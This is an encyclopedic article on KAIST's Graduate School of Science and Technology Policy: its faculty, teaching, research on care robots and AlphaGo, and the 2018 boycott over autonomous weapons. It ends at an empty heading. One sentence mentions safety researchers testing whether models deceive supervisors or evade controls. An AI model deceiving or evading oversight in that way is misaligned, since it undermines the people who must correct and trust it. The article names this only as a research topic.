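# The KAIST Graduate School of Science and Technology Policy and AI governance in South Korea

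## What is the KAIST Graduate School of Science and Technology Policy?

The Graduate School of Science and Technology Policy (STP; in Korean 과학기술정책대학원) is a small department of KAIST, a state-founded science and technology university in Daejeon, South Korea. Most of its professors are historians, philosophers or social scientists. They study how governments and societies deal with science and technology, including research funding, nuclear power, care robots and artificial intelligence. The school trains master's and doctoral students and offers a minor to KAIST undergraduates.

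The South Korean government set up KAIST's predecessor, the Korea Advanced Institute of Science, in 1971. KAIST dates its present name to a merger in 1980 and its move to Daejeon to 1989. In a summary of its first fifty years, KAIST describes its purpose as education and research "to meet the national development goals". AI has lately become central to that purpose. The Ministry of Science and ICT (MSIT), which is responsible for research policy, and KAIST launched a separate AI College with places for 300 students, according to Asia Business Daily's *KAIST to Establish AI College with 300 Students*. KAIST's new president, Bae Chung-sik, wants every KAIST professor to hold an adjunct post there, according to Money Today's *All 750 KAIST professors to become adjunct faculty of the 'AI College'*. That would include the professors at STP, which is a separate, older body in the College of Liberal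 Arts and Convergence Science.

### Founding and leadership

It is uncertain when STP began. The best evidence is the Korean Academy of Science and Technology's *PARK, Buhm Soon*, a record of the career of STP's first known head, a historian of science. It lists Park as head of STP from 2008 to 2015, but as a member of KAIST's School of Humanities and Social Sciences until 2010 and a professor in STP only from that year. Most likely, STP started around 2008 as a programme taught by humanities faculty and became a department with its own professors in 2010. The dates fit this account but don't prove it, since people often give an early post the name it acquired later. Both the graduate school and the minor existed by November 2012, the date of KAIST's *[STP 학과설명회] 과학기술정책대학원 및 과학기술정책학 부전공프로그램 학과설명회* (2012), an invitation to an information session about the two.

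The school's teaching suggests why an engineering university wanted a policy school more clearly than any founding document does. In KAIST's *Undergraduate Minor Program*, the school addresses "aspiring S&T leaders" who need to learn how policymaking works and which institutions and political forces affect research. KAIST's graduates go on to run laboratories, companies and ministries, and an engineering degree teaches them little about any of that.

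So Young Kim, a political scientist, also headed the school, as KAIST's *So Young Kim* records. She has since become the university's dean of international cooperation, according to 박 (2026), in *[인사] KAIST*, a list of July appointments for the news site ZDNet Korea. Chihyung Jeon, who studies the relations between people and machines, was head of STP in May 2026.

### The disciplines

STP's doctoral students take qualifying examinations in fields that individual professors supervise, so the list of fields is a fair guide to what the school regards as its expertise. The table shows these fields and the professors' doctorates, both as KAIST listed them in April 2024.

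| Professor | Doctorate | Examination fields |
|---|---|---|
| Buhm Soon Park | History of science, Johns Hopkins, 1999 | History of science; biomedical and health policy |
| So Young Kim | Political science, Northwestern, 2004 | Public policy; quantitative analysis in public policy |
| Grant Fisher | Philosophy of science, Leeds, 2004 | Philosophy of science policy; higher education policy |
| Chihyung Jeon | Science, technology and society, MIT, 2010 | Science and technology studies; mobility studies |
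| Moonjung Choi | Social welfare, Case Western Reserve, 2010 | Social justice and technology; aging and technology policy |
| Hyung Seok Kim | Economics, Columbia, 2009 | Technological change and economic growth; macroeconomic theory and policy |
| Kyung Ryul Park | Management (information systems), LSE, 2018 | Development policy; public management and information systems |

None of the fourteen fields has AI in its title. Dasom Lee, a sociologist and the professor whose work centres on AI regulation, joined in 2022 and did not yet have an examination field. The 2024 staff list also included part-time and visiting members from outside academia, among them a former vice minister for ICT, a former ambassador to the international organisations in Vienna and a policy adviser on trust and safety at Google.

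The staff has changed somewhat since then. The programme of a conference the school held in May 2026 lists Jongsik Yi and Jae-Yong Choung as STP professors (KAIST, 2026), neither of whom was among the examiners two years earlier. Jeon, Lee, Choi (as "Moon Choi", the name she often publishes under) and Seokkyun Woo, who studies how science is organised, were still there. Buhm Soon Park now holds an endowed chair, according to his page, *Buhm Soon Park*, and Kyung Ryul Park has become an associate professor, according to KAIST's *Experts*.

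Much of the school's research belongs to science and technology studies (STS), the study of how science, technology and society shape one another. STS researchers often do fieldwork or work in archives. KAIST described several student projects in 2024. One doctoral student had spent a year observing how disabled people, roboticists and medical staff worked together to engineer walking for the Cybathlon, a competition for users of assistive technology. Heesun Shin was examining the simulated human worlds in which engineers develop disaster robots and care robots. Heewon Kim was tracing computerised facial expression recognition back to Cold War behavioural scientists who were looking for expressions common to all humans. Researchers on projects like these study the machine along with the people around it and the assumptions about them that its designers have built in.

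Responsible innovation is a second term that recurs in the school's work. It means considering a technology's social effects, together with the people it will affect, while engineers are still designing it. One practical reason is that changing a design on paper costs much less than changing it after a city has bought the technology. Lee is the idea's main proponent at STP. KAIST's *Dasom Lee* lists her specialities as the regulation of AI and the social problems of cyber-physical systems, in which software senses and controls physical equipment, as in an automated car or a smart power grid.

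Members of STP may approach AI regulation quite differently from academic lawyers, who interpret a statute by asking what a duty requires, whom it binds and how a court would apply it. None of the school's core professors in 2024 held a doctorate in law. Lee's laboratory treats rules as data about societies. KAIST lists the laboratory's methods as statistics, content analysis, discourse analysis and qualitative comparative analysis, a technique for finding which combinations of conditions go with an outcome across a modest number of cases. These methods suit questions such as why countries regulate automated cars differently and whether their rules could converge, but they are much less useful for deciding whether a company has broken a particular rule.

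STP differs even more from a technical AI safety group. Researchers in such a group train AI models, examine their internal workings and test whether they will deceive a supervisor or evade a control. None of the nine research groups that KAIST described in 2024 did this. STP's researchers can explain how a care home comes to depend on a robot, or why officials chose to fund it, but they have to go to computer scientists for evidence on whether a language model's safety training will hold.

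### Degrees

A master's degree at STP requires at least 33 credits. Students earn six from compulsory courses in the subject, at least 15 from electives, at least nine from research and three from a university course in scientific writing. They also complete a short unit called Ethics and Safety. A doctorate requires at least 66 credits, including at least 30 for research, and students can count master's coursework towards the total. Doctoral students must pass qualifying examinations in three fields and may retake each examination once.

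KAIST gives master's students two years to write a thesis and doctoral students four years to finish a dissertation. The school takes applicants from science, engineering, medicine, law, the humanities and the social sciences. Its students in 2024 included an army officer who had worked on military innovation policy, an aerospace engineer with two decades in the industry and a former newspaper reporter. The government pays all tuition and expenses for students with a KAIST scholarship; other students pay for themselves or have an employer who pays.

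Graduates tend to go into research or the agencies that manage it. According to KAIST's *Announcements* for 2023 and 2024, for example, Hanbyul Jeong joined KISTEP, the state institute that evaluates and plans research spending, and others took research posts at Northwestern, Seoul National and Jeju National universities.

Most KAIST students who encounter the school probably do so through its undergraduate minor. The minor requires 18 credits, including one of two core courses, and students can earn research credit through an internship. Students admitted since 2016 cannot count the same credits towards another major or minor, so the minor takes an engineering student significant extra time.

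### Teaching on AI and ethics

Lee has taught the courses most directly related to AI. Her curriculum vitae lists an undergraduate course, "AI, Big Data, and Society", and a graduate course on AI and cyber-physical systems policy, both from 2023 (Lee, 2024). That year, KAIST gave her 10 million won, a little over $8,000, to develop AI teaching. She also taught "Digitalization and Sustainability", and took charge of the minor in 2024.

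Kyung Ryul Park approaches the subject from the study of economic development. His courses, which he describes in KAIST's *Teaching*, include "Digital Transformation and Sustainable Development", last given in spring 2025, on how digital technology helps and harms poorer countries. Undergraduates in his "Science and Technology in Future Society" read classic texts and take turns leading discussions that relate the reading to real policy cases. He also teaches a course on energy technology with professors of chemical and civil engineering, in which students run workshops and visit research institutes. In his survey course, which was compulsory for graduate students when he taught it between 2020 and 2022, he asked questions that also apply to AI: whether technological development always benefits the public, whether anyone can govern the change, and who then holds the power and the responsibility.

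Neither professor lists a course with "responsible innovation" or "AI ethics" in its title. Both are themes in STP courses on other subjects. Alice Oh in the School of Computing teaches KAIST's *[CS.50705] AI Ethics / Spring 2026* (2026). The School of Computing also runs an undergraduate class, KAIST's *CS489 Computer Ethics and Social Issues (Autumn 2024)* (2024), with debates, projects and lectures on topics such as copyright. A KAIST student who wants to study AI ethics may therefore never take a course at STP.

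### The mission and the research

In KAIST's *About us*, STP says it produces policy knowledge to create a "diverse, democratic and just society". It also aims to "humanize" science and technology and to shape "the deep futures of the planet".

The nine research groups of 2024 reflect the mission's three ideals of justice, diversity and democracy unevenly. Justice is the best represented. Choi's group works on technology and social justice, mainly for older and disabled people, and the disaster historian Scott Knowles's group aims to support what it calls disaster justice. Diversity appears in So Young Kim's work on policy for women in science. No group lists democracy as a subject, and the closest is Jeon's interest in how people might imagine a livable world "by designing and debating technologies". Hyung Seok Kim's group studies business cycles and long-run growth. So Young Kim's main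 question, how and why a state should mobilise public resources for science, would have been familiar to the officials who set up KAIST in 1971. The mission describes the school's work on STS and social justice well, but the school's economists and research policy specialists work in an older tradition, in which science serves national development.

AI was a modest part of the school's work. Three of the nine groups, those of Lee, Choi and Kyung Ryul Park, named it as a subject, and Jeon's staff profile also listed AI and robot policy. The four talks that KAIST advertised for spring 2024 were about semiconductors, genetics, North Korea's nuclear weapons and risk-taking in scientific careers. The larger funding was also for other subjects. Lee's grant for research on AI regulation was worth 50 million won (about $42,000) over three years. She was also an investigator on a grant of 9.75 billion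 won, nearly 200 times as much, held by KAIST's Center for Anthropocene Studies. The Anthropocene is a proposed name for the period in which human activity has become a main force changing the Earth. The comparison is rough, since the first was a starting grant for one new professor and the second supported a whole centre.

### The 2026 conference

By 2026 AI was higher on the school's agenda. From 11 to 15 May the school held its first international conference with a partner, the 2026 Daejeon Conference on Science and Innovation Policy, which was free to attend (KAIST, 2026). KAIST's announcement opens with how fast AI is advancing. The co-host was the Jimmy and Rosalynn Carter School of Public Policy at the Georgia Institute of Technology in Atlanta, which the announcement calls only "the School of Public Policy". Its chair, Cassidy Sugimoto, and Jeon both gave welcome addresses.

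The conference had three sections. In the Anthropocene studies section, Buhm Soon Park gave the keynote on capitalism and climate, and other speakers discussed hydrogen energy and the history of flood forecasting on the Han River. The innovation policy section covered the tools governments use to steer technology, such as research subsidies, regulation and public procurement. Li Tang of Fudan University in Shanghai gave its keynote.

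The third section, AI-Society-Policy, took up all of 14 May. Graduate students presented work on the rhetoric of "innovation" in the dispute over AI and copyright, on AI patents in the United States and China, and on how generative AI affects programming. Two associate experts from the United Nations spoke at lunch, one of them on the organisation's recent initiatives in AI governance. In the evening, Alice Oh of the School of Computing spoke about language and vision models for a multilingual world. Rosa Lee, of a government-funded institute for information society research, presented an expert ranking of priorities for the ethical governance of AI-driven cities. Dasom Lee, by then an associate professor, gave a talk titled "Watched to Be Safe" on what she called the "hidden bargain" of automated cars.

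The programme's speakers discussed AI that people already encounter at work, in the street or in copyright disputes. No title in the programme concerned aligning advanced models or the risk of losing control of them, although those questions were already prominent elsewhere in AI policy. On the last morning, Justin Biddle of Georgia Tech gave the plenary lecture, on taking sides in AI governance and what he called the "triangle of responsible innovation".

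## What have its researchers found about robots, AI and Korean society?

Chihyung Jeon and his students have done most of the school's research on robots. They have sat in on classes at a health centre, visited older people at home and followed a team of robotics engineers, and found that people do a lot of work to make a robot useful.

### AlphaGo and the "alpha human"

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program, beat Lee Sedol at the board game Go by four games to one in Seoul. Lee was one of the best players of the modern era and had predicted he would win by a landslide. Koreans soon spoke of an "AlphaGo shock". In *“Alphago Shock” and AI’s Effect on Korean Society*, Maeng (2018) studied who used this phrase and another buzzword of the time, "the Fourth Industrial Revolution", and the rhetoric around them.

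In *포스트휴먼은 어떻게 오는가* ("Enter Posthuman", 2017), Jeon treated the match as a public event. He compared it with that October's Cybathlon in Zurich and asked how something that people call posthuman enters a society. He modelled his approach on a study by the historians Steven Shapin and Simon Schaffer of how experimenters in seventeenth-century England persuaded others to accept their results as facts. The experimenters needed equipment, a way of writing that turned distant readers into witnesses, and rules for settling disputes. Jeon looked for the modern counterparts of all three.

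During the match, a DeepMind researcher sat opposite Lee and placed AlphaGo's stones for it. Reporters around the world described the program's play as creative and human-like. Afterwards the Korea Baduk Association, which governs professional Go in South Korea, gave it an honorary ninth dan, the top rank. Jeon concluded that people should pay less attention to how capable such a machine is and more to whether, and on what terms, society recognises it. A drawback of this advice is that the terms a society should set depend heavily on what the machine can do.

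Jeon's better-known article on the period, "The Alpha Human versus the Korean" (2018), published in *East Asian Science, Technology and Society* (EASTS), describes two pictures of the human being that were circulating in South Korea. The "alpha human" is the person whom researchers, entrepreneurs, policymakers and journalists expect biomedicine, AI and robotics to produce, someone who will live for a very long time, perhaps forever. "The Korean" is the person described by statistics on births, inequality and suicide, whose survival is in doubt.

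The two pictures appeared close together in Jeon's sources. On 1 January 2016 the broadcaster JTBC showed a programme about the coming "alpha human", and on the same day the newspaper *Kyunghyang Shinmun* printed a "Declaration on the Doomed Nation". On 12 March, during the Go match, the *Chosun Ilbo* ran a headline saying that humankind would disappear by 2100 and that AlphaGo was the signal. That December the magazine *Weekly Chosun* discussed AlphaGo under the heading "Person of the Year". Jeon notes that people almost never use *inmul*, the Korean word for "person" in that heading, for anything nonhuman.

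He objects that people who imagine the alpha human leave out where and how anyone lives. The alpha human can therefore offer Koreans a fantasy of escape but no idea of what they might do together about their problems.

Because this argument is about images, it can't establish whether enthusiasm for AI made inequality or suicide worse. It also relies on press coverage. Minocher (2024), in *The technological drama of AI*, observes that scholarly work on AlphaGo often centres on media coverage, and instead examines what professional and amateur Go players wrote online between 2016 and 2020. The contrast between the two figures may also be too simple. By the time Jeon's article came out, South Korean cities were already buying robots for poor and lonely old people, who clearly belong to "the Korean". Jeon and his students went to see what happened to those robots.

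### The robot in the dementia class

Jeon, Heesun Shin, Sungeun Kim and Hanbyul Jeong observed classes that used Silbot, a "dementia-prevention robot", at a regional health centre in South Korea. Each class had a human instructor, the robot and a group of older students. They published the study in the journal *Interaction Studies* in 2020, after a 2018 conference version, *Talking Over the Robot*.

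The researchers call the relationship between instructor and robot a "strained collaboration". Silbot had limited abilities and was socially awkward, so the instructors compensated with their tone of voice, their movements and their own teaching techniques. Sometimes they talked over it. Part of the strain came from uncertainty about whether Silbot was a teacher, whom it would be rude to interrupt, or a piece of teaching equipment. The instructors switched between these two views of it, bringing the robot forward when it helped and ignoring it when it got in the way.

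Jeon and his colleagues documented how instructors do this work at one health centre, but they didn't measure how common it is elsewhere or test whether the classes prevent dementia. To test that, researchers would have to compare people who attended with similar people who didn't. If the students in a robot class did better in such a trial, a skilled instructor might be part of the reason, and a health centre that bought the robot without the instructor might not get the same result. Jeon and his colleagues therefore want designers and evaluators to consider the instructor, the robot and the students together.

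### The robot grandchild

The group's most detailed study is of Hyodol, a soft doll shaped like a seven-year-old child. Its name combines *hyo*, the Korean word for filial piety, with "doll". Hyodol reminds its owner to take pills and eat meals, plays songs and religious chants, runs quizzes and responds to stroking with affectionate phrases. In *The Robotic Multi-Care Network*, Shin and Jeon (2024) followed the doll from company training sessions into people's homes.

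The state is the main buyer of Hyodol robots, over 90% of which have been distributed through public welfare institutions. In 2020, 35.1% of older South Koreans lived alone, and welfare offices expected a shortage of carers. Guro-gu, a district of Seoul, budgeted 200 million won for 225 robots, or about 890,000 won (roughly $800) each. Sales rose sharply during the pandemic because officials hoped that robots could provide care without human contact. In *What hinders robotic care*, Shin and Jeon (2022) put the total since the 2017 launch at almost 6,000 robots, and two years later they put it at more than 10,000.

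From 2020 the two researchers attended training sessions, presentation ceremonies and home installations, and interviewed company staff, welfare managers, home-visit caregivers and older people. One older woman, whom they call Sun-Oak, was in her eighties and lived with a grandson who was about to leave for military service. A welfare worker arrived with the doll and an instructor from the company. At first Sun-Oak only glanced at it. Her visitors got her to press its ears and hands, and when it asked about her childhood, they repeated the question and responded warmly to her answers. She told them about her parents and brothers. Only the visitors could follow what she said, because Hyodol ran on prepared scripts.

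Every installation also sets up a system for watching the user. The robot sends data to a server, where at least three people can see it: the home-visit caregiver, a manager at the welfare institution and someone at the company. The app marks active users in green, disconnected robots in grey and people who may be in trouble in red. Many red marks are false alarms, because a robot that is upside down or under a pile of clothes can't detect movement. But sometimes a user has collapsed, so someone has to telephone or visit to check.

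Much of this falls to the home-visit caregivers, who are contract workers and usually women in their forties or fifties. On average they already make two calls and one visit a week to each client. With Hyodol they also manage the app, deal with breakdowns, coax clients into using the doll and find a new recipient when someone dies. They get the app's alerts after working hours unless they turn them off. Shin and Jeon conclude that the robot moves care work around and brings in more people to do it. Caregivers and managers were still willing to continue because they had seen how much pleasure the doll gave.

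*The Robotic Multi-Care Network* acknowledges that researchers elsewhere have found much the same. James Wright found that staff and residents at a Japanese care home did not want to rely on a lifting robot alone, because they thought human touch was essential to trust. Martin Chevallier watched caregivers in a French nursing home work to interest indifferent residents in Paro, a robot seal. Shin and Jeon add an account of what happens when a robot enters a national welfare system, with its budgets and employment contracts.

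Short-term funding is a serious weakness of Hyodol programmes. Government money usually lasts two fiscal years, and when it runs out, the data connection and repairs stop. Few users can afford to pay for these themselves, so the institution must raise money, leave people with a disconnected doll or take the doll away. Some users become so attached that they resist giving it up even for a week's repair. Policy scholars use the term "anticipatory governance" for preparing institutions for a technology's possible effects before they are certain. In this case the grant's end date is known from the start, so a city could plan for it before handing out the first robot.

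#### Does Hyodol help the people who get it?

Some users clearly love Hyodol. Eun-Jeong, who was 84 and had suffered from severe depression, answered everything the doll said, and her caregiver thought it had changed her life. She knew it was a machine. *AI Robots and Dolls for Elderly Care* (Jung and Kim, 2026) also describes strong emotional reactions to Hyodol. Other users used it to reach their caregivers. One man recorded the message "I want to die today" on his robot and left the house. Social workers who heard it the next day rushed over and found that he was out feeding pigeons. They believed he had wanted their attention but thought they were too busy to give it.

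The manufacturer, Hyodol, goes much further, advertising "proven efficacies" that include less depression, fewer suicidal thoughts and more reliable use of medicines. It lists Shin and Jeon's 2024 paper among its supporting research, but Shin and Jeon measured none of these outcomes. The paper's 73% usage rate came from the company.

Other researchers have studied Hyodol's therapeutic effects directly, and *Effects of Social Care Robots on Depression and Psychosocial Well-being*, by Jin, Shin and Kim, reviews recent trials of social robots to identify what makes the robots more or less effective. The fieldwork suggests that the robot's own effect is hard to isolate in any such trial, because Hyodol comes with visitors, phone calls and several people checking an app. If a lonely person feels better afterwards, the extra human attention may be part of the reason. A good test would compare people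 given Hyodol with people given the same extra attention but no robot. The result would help a city decide whether to spend money on the robots or on caregivers' hours.

Shin and Jeon may be too generous about the monitoring. They describe the people around the app as a "loose yet sympathetic" network, and their evidence for its benefits is good. But in one scene, the son of an 88-year-old woman answers several questions on her behalf and then gains access to data on her movements and her interactions with the doll. In their account, nobody asks her whether she minds. The researchers also relied on the company and welfare centres for access, which probably made it harder to meet people who had refused the robot or sent it back.

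The version of Hyodol in this fieldwork is old by AI standards. Some newspapers called it an "AI grandchild", but in 2023 a company representative told Aju Daily that it could not understand what people said, and that a version with a large language model would follow. A doll that can hold a conversation might need less help from a caregiver on the first day, and it might also create stronger attachments. Shin and Jeon's findings about false alarms, short grants and overworked caregivers probably still apply, because they have little to do with how well the doll talks.

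### Autonomy that people and robots share

In a 2021 Korean article, Miryang Kang, Shin and Jeon propose in the subtitle that people and robots produce autonomy together and distribute it between them. Engineers, by contrast, often speak of autonomy as something a robot has more or less of. KAIST lists the article among Jeon's publications under the title *자율보행체*, roughly "autonomous walking body".

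Walking was also the subject of Kang's master's thesis, which Jeon supervised. Kang (2020), in *Neither human nor robotic*, observed a South Korean team developing an exoskeleton, a wearable robot, for people with paralysed legs. In such a device, motors move the wearer's legs, but the wearer typically keeps balance with crutches and decides where to go. Since neither the robot nor the wearer could walk alone, it makes little sense to ask how autonomous the robot is without considering the wearer.

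A later robot poses some difficulty for this view. KAIST (2024) announced an exoskeleton, the WalkON Suit F1, that walks up to a paralysed person by itself so that the person can put it on from a wheelchair without help. The robot does more on its own than earlier models, and the wearer depends less on other people. This can be described as a new distribution of autonomy, with a smaller share for the helper, but so can almost any design. The idea will be more useful to engineers if they can also use it to identify which designs leave the wearer better off.

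Shared autonomy also makes blame harder to assign. Jeon co-wrote *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (2021) with Gabriel Lima, Meeyoung Cha and others. Wanting to punish a machine is understandable when it appears to have acted by itself. But while a court can fine a manufacturer or imprison a negligent operator, a robot has no money and doesn't value liberty.

### Automated cars and an ageing society

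Dasom Lee's AI CPS Policy Lab studies self-driving cars that exchange data, whose failures can kill bystanders, as well as smart meters and smart grids. The lab has partners in the United States, the Netherlands, Germany and France. Before joining STP, Lee held a tenured post at the University of Twente in the Netherlands.

Much of her work, according to KAIST, concerns harmonisation, or bringing different countries' rules closer together. The argument for it is that manufacturers can test cars more cheaply under one set of safety rules than under a different set in every market, and regulators can learn from accidents abroad. The argument against it is that roads, driving habits and privacy laws differ, and any mistake in a common rule affects every country that adopts it. Countries may find it harder to agree on rules for data than for brakes, because a car that monitors the road also records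 people who never consented to it. Lee's 2026 conference talk, "Watched to Be Safe", was about this kind of trade-off between safety and privacy, which Hyodol also involves.

Lee's laboratory also wants automated transport to benefit the environment. Whether it will is an open question in transport policy. A computer may drive more efficiently than a person, but people who can work or sleep in a car may travel further.

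Moonjung Choi's research on technology focuses on people who are likely to have trouble with it. According to KAIST, her group's work on older and disabled people includes transport and aims to supply evidence for policy. In 2016 she and Yumin Lee presented an analysis of how South Korean news media covered "lonely deaths", in which people die alone and may lie undiscovered for days. Jeon cited it in "The Alpha Human versus the Korean". Hyodol's motion alarm is one technical response to this problem, but its false alarms show how much it still depends on a caregiver having time to call.

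### The Center for Anthropocene Studies

Buhm Soon Park, a historian of science who first studied chemistry, has long been interested in how new academic fields form between existing ones. The KAIST Center for Anthropocene Studies is his attempt to build such a field. His speaker profile in *The World We've Never Experienced*, SDF's online forum programme from October 2020, named him as the Center's director and described the Center as recently established. According to the profile, its researchers wanted to move away from a human-centred understanding of global crises and study nature and culture together.

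The National Research Foundation of Korea, a state agency, and KAIST fund the Center. According to *KAIST Center for Anthropocene Studies*, a profile by the Amsterdam arts organisation Framer Framed, the Center's slogan is "Human and Earth in the Anthropocene", and it hopes to change public policy and art as well as academic research. The Center treats the Anthropocene as both a proposal in geology and a new way of seeing the world.

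In March 2024 the International Union of Geological Sciences confirmed a vote against making the Anthropocene a formal epoch. Supporters of the proposal and many opponents agree that human activity has transformed the planet, but they disagreed about whether to record this as a formal epoch starting in the mid-twentieth century. The Center can continue its research on policy and culture without a formal epoch, but it can no longer present the term as one geologists may soon adopt.

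## Why did AI researchers boycott KAIST in 2018, and what did the boycott change?

In April 2018, more than 50 AI researchers from other countries announced a boycott of KAIST because its engineers were starting a project with an arms company. The researchers feared that KAIST would help build autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action. They called off the boycott five days later, after KAIST's president promised not to develop such weapons. But KAIST kept working with the company and has since taken on much more military AI research.

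### The centre and the newspaper report

On 20 February 2018 KAIST and Hanwha Systems, a South Korean defence electronics company, opened the Research Center for the Convergence of National Defense and Artificial Intelligence. KAIST later removed the announcement from its website, but New Atlas had quoted its list of four projects. These were command and decision systems, navigation for very large unmanned undersea vehicles, aircraft training systems, and software to track and recognise objects.

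The Korea Times article *Hanwha, KAIST to develop AI weapons* (Jun, 2018) alarmed researchers abroad. It reported that the partners were "joining the global competition to develop autonomous arms", that 25 KAIST researchers would take part, and that Hanwha hoped to finish all four projects by the end of the year. It described AI arms as weapons that would find and destroy targets without human control, such as a missile that adjusts its own speed and altitude, unmanned submarines and armed quadcopters.

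Read closely, the article gives those as examples of AI weapons in general. Only the submarine matches one of the centre's four projects, which the article lists separately. Other journalists combined the two lists. Fortune (2018), for example, reported, citing local news, that the project aimed to create software for missiles, submarines and armed quadcopters by the end of 2018.

### The open letter

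The critics first wrote privately. On 5 March the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018), a coalition that wants a treaty against autonomous weapons, wrote to South Korea's foreign minister to ask what the centre was for, and copied in KAIST's president, Sung-Chul Shin. Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at the University of New South Wales in Sydney, also wrote to Shin. In Hsu's *Boycott Threat Terminated 'Killer Robot' Project*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell said that, as far as he knew, neither the campaign nor Walsh had received a reply. After two weeks Walsh proposed a boycott.

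The *Open Letter to Professor Sung-Chul Shin, President of KAIST* (2018) is dated March and became public on 4 April. It carries 57 names from 30 countries and territories, although the press release that ended the boycott counted 56 signatories. The signatories included Russell, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. No signatory gave a South Korean affiliation. The signatories said they would not visit KAIST, host its researchers or contribute to any research project involving it until its president gave assurances that the centre would not develop "autonomous weapons lacking meaningful human control".

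This was a fairly modest demand, because KAIST could meet it without closing the centre, ending its partnership with Hanwha or giving up military research. Walsh himself thought robots should clear minefields so that nobody had to risk their life doing it.

The signatories mainly warned of an arms race. They expected autonomous weapons to make wars faster and larger, and to end up in the hands of despots and terrorists. An open letter signed by thousands of AI researchers in 2015 had argued that these weapons might spread easily because, unlike nuclear weapons, they need no rare materials or enormous budgets. If that is right, a leading university that helps develop them does harm even if its own government behaves well, because it improves the technology and gives other countries a reason to hurry.

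Some signatories also had a moral objection that didn't depend on the risk of an arms race. Bengio told Hsu that machines don't understand moral values, so a human should have a significant part in any decision that puts lives at stake. Russell compared AI researchers who refuse this work to doctors who refuse to take part in executions.

The choice of partner made things worse for KAIST. According to the letter's background note, the Hanwha group was involved in making cluster munitions, which are banned by an international convention that South Korea has not joined, and Norway had excluded Hanwha from its state investment fund. Hanwha Systems replied that a different company, Hanwha Corporation, made the munitions. The boycott's organisers also blamed Hanwha Systems for the SGR-A1, a sentry gun for the border with North Korea, but Samsung Techwin developed it with Korea University. Samsung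 Techwin is now Hanwha Aerospace, a separate company in the Hanwha group.

### What KAIST promised

KAIST had not answered the March letters, but it responded to the boycott within hours, according to the Taipei Times (2018). President Shin said he was "saddened". The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against autonomous weapons, reproduces much of his statement in *AI and Robotics Researchers Boycott South Korea Tech Institute* (Conn, 2018). He denied that KAIST meant to develop "lethal autonomous weapons systems and killer robots". He also said KAIST would not conduct research "counter to human dignity including autonomous weapons lacking meaningful human control".

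The last five words come from the open letter. The signatories had asked for an assurance about the centre, but the president gave one about all of KAIST. He also said the centre's research did "not target individual attacks". This odd phrase may be a reply to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which had asked in March how humans would keep control "over individual attacks".

However, neither he nor the signatories defined "meaningful human control". It could mean that a person approves every shot, or only that a person decides where and when to switch the weapon on. Walsh immediately asked how anyone could control an unmanned submarine that was underwater and unable to communicate.

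The promise also concerned weapons, while the centre was developing parts of larger systems. Object-recognition software can help a sailor read a sonar screen or help a torpedo select a ship. KAIST might keep its promise and still give Hanwha something that another engineer could put into an autonomous weapon. HeraldK's *Korea's KAIST rebuts global boycott* reports that the president's statement described the centre's aims as logistics, unmanned navigation and aviation training. This description omitted command systems and object tracking, the two projects closest to a decision about whom to attack. The university did name both in the account of the centre that the Taipei Times published, so it wasn't hiding them, but it never explained what limits applied to them.

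No one arranged for outsiders to check on KAIST. Walsh told Times Higher Education that KAIST had left "some questions unanswered" (*Korean university warned of boycott over 'killer robot' fears*, 2018). He still consulted the other signatories, and they ended the boycott on 9 April. Walsh had hoped to influence a new round of talks between governments on autonomous weapons, which began in Geneva the same day.

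### Was the criticism fair?

One reply open to KAIST and its defenders was that the press had misreported the centre's purpose. This is a fair complaint about missiles and quadcopters, since no description of the four projects includes either, but it is much weaker about the word "weapons". According to Park Jae-hyuk's 2018 Korea Times article, *Global AI experts boycott KAIST over 'killer robots'*, the partners' own press release had announced that they were joining the competition to develop autonomous arms, and Hanwha Systems' chief executive had spoken of combining AI with existing "weapons systems". After the boycott began, KAIST called Hanwha Systems an "IT firm". Readers abroad who had seen the February coverage and heard nothing from KAIST for weeks had reason to worry.

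The other reply was that South Korea faces a real military threat from North Korea, which has nuclear weapons and a very large army. Korea Peace Now (2020), a campaign that opposes autonomous weapons, quotes an official commitment to counter that threat through "collaboration in robotics and autonomous technologies". South Korea is also running short of young men to conscript, so it can't simply put more soldiers on the border.

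Walsh answered that any program can be hacked, so bad actors such as North Korea would remove whatever ethical safeguards the designers had built in and might use the weapons for their own purposes. This is a strong objection to the idea that robots would fight more ethically than soldiers, but a weaker answer to a South Korean general who expects the North to build such weapons whatever KAIST does. To address that concern, the critics needed a treaty that North Korea would obey, and the talks in Geneva were far from producing one. The talks work by consensus, so a few governments can block a ban that most of the others want.

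Researchers also disagreed about the method. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, thought it "a bit extreme" to boycott a whole university over one laboratory, as Crowder (2018) recounts in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Taken literally, the boycott covered STP too, and would have cut off the historians and sociologists at KAIST who were most likely to share the signatories' concerns. But a boycott of the centre alone would probably have achieved nothing, since few signatories had any reason to work with it. They had influence because KAIST's other departments wanted foreign collaborators.

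### Did the boycott work?

The boycott got KAIST to respond. Its president had ignored polite enquiries for about a month, but made a public commitment almost immediately after researchers announced the boycott. The press deserves some of the credit, since KAIST issued its denial after Times Higher Education contacted it about the letter.

It's much harder to show that KAIST gave anything up. KAIST is a state-founded university, and its promise closely matched the South Korean government's stated position. At a United Nations meeting in 2015, the South Korean delegation had said it was "wary of fully autonomous weapons systems that remove meaningful human control", citing ethics, malfunctions and gaps in accountability. If the president was right that the centre had never intended to build such weapons, KAIST had no project to cancel.

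According to Park Jae-hyuk, KAIST said on 5 April, the day after the letter appeared, that it would continue both its cooperation with Hanwha and its defence research. The headline "Boycott Threat Terminated 'Killer Robot' Project" is therefore wrong. It is unclear whether the centre finished its four projects by the end of 2018. Russell said of the result, "Short of repudiating the contract itself, this was the best we could hope for." He added that many signatories wanted to monitor KAIST's work to see whether the declaration meant anything.

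The boycott's main gain was a commitment from KAIST that critics can hold it to. KAIST does not seem to have made one before April 2018, and a government's statement at a UN meeting doesn't bind a university laboratory. The South Korean government's position barely changed. In 2019 it said it was committed to developing "realistic international norms" on autonomous weapons "in the long-term", which is well short of supporting a ban.

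Later evidence suggests the signatories had picked a good issue for a boycott. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a survey of machine learning researchers, found that 58% strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, while only 6% strongly opposed work on military logistics. About 31% said they would resign or threaten to resign if their own organisation decided to work on such weapons. People often don't follow through on such statements, but a university that recruits internationally would still have to take those figures seriously. The survey also suggests that a boycott over most of KAIST's other defence work would attract far fewer signatures.

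### Where was STP?

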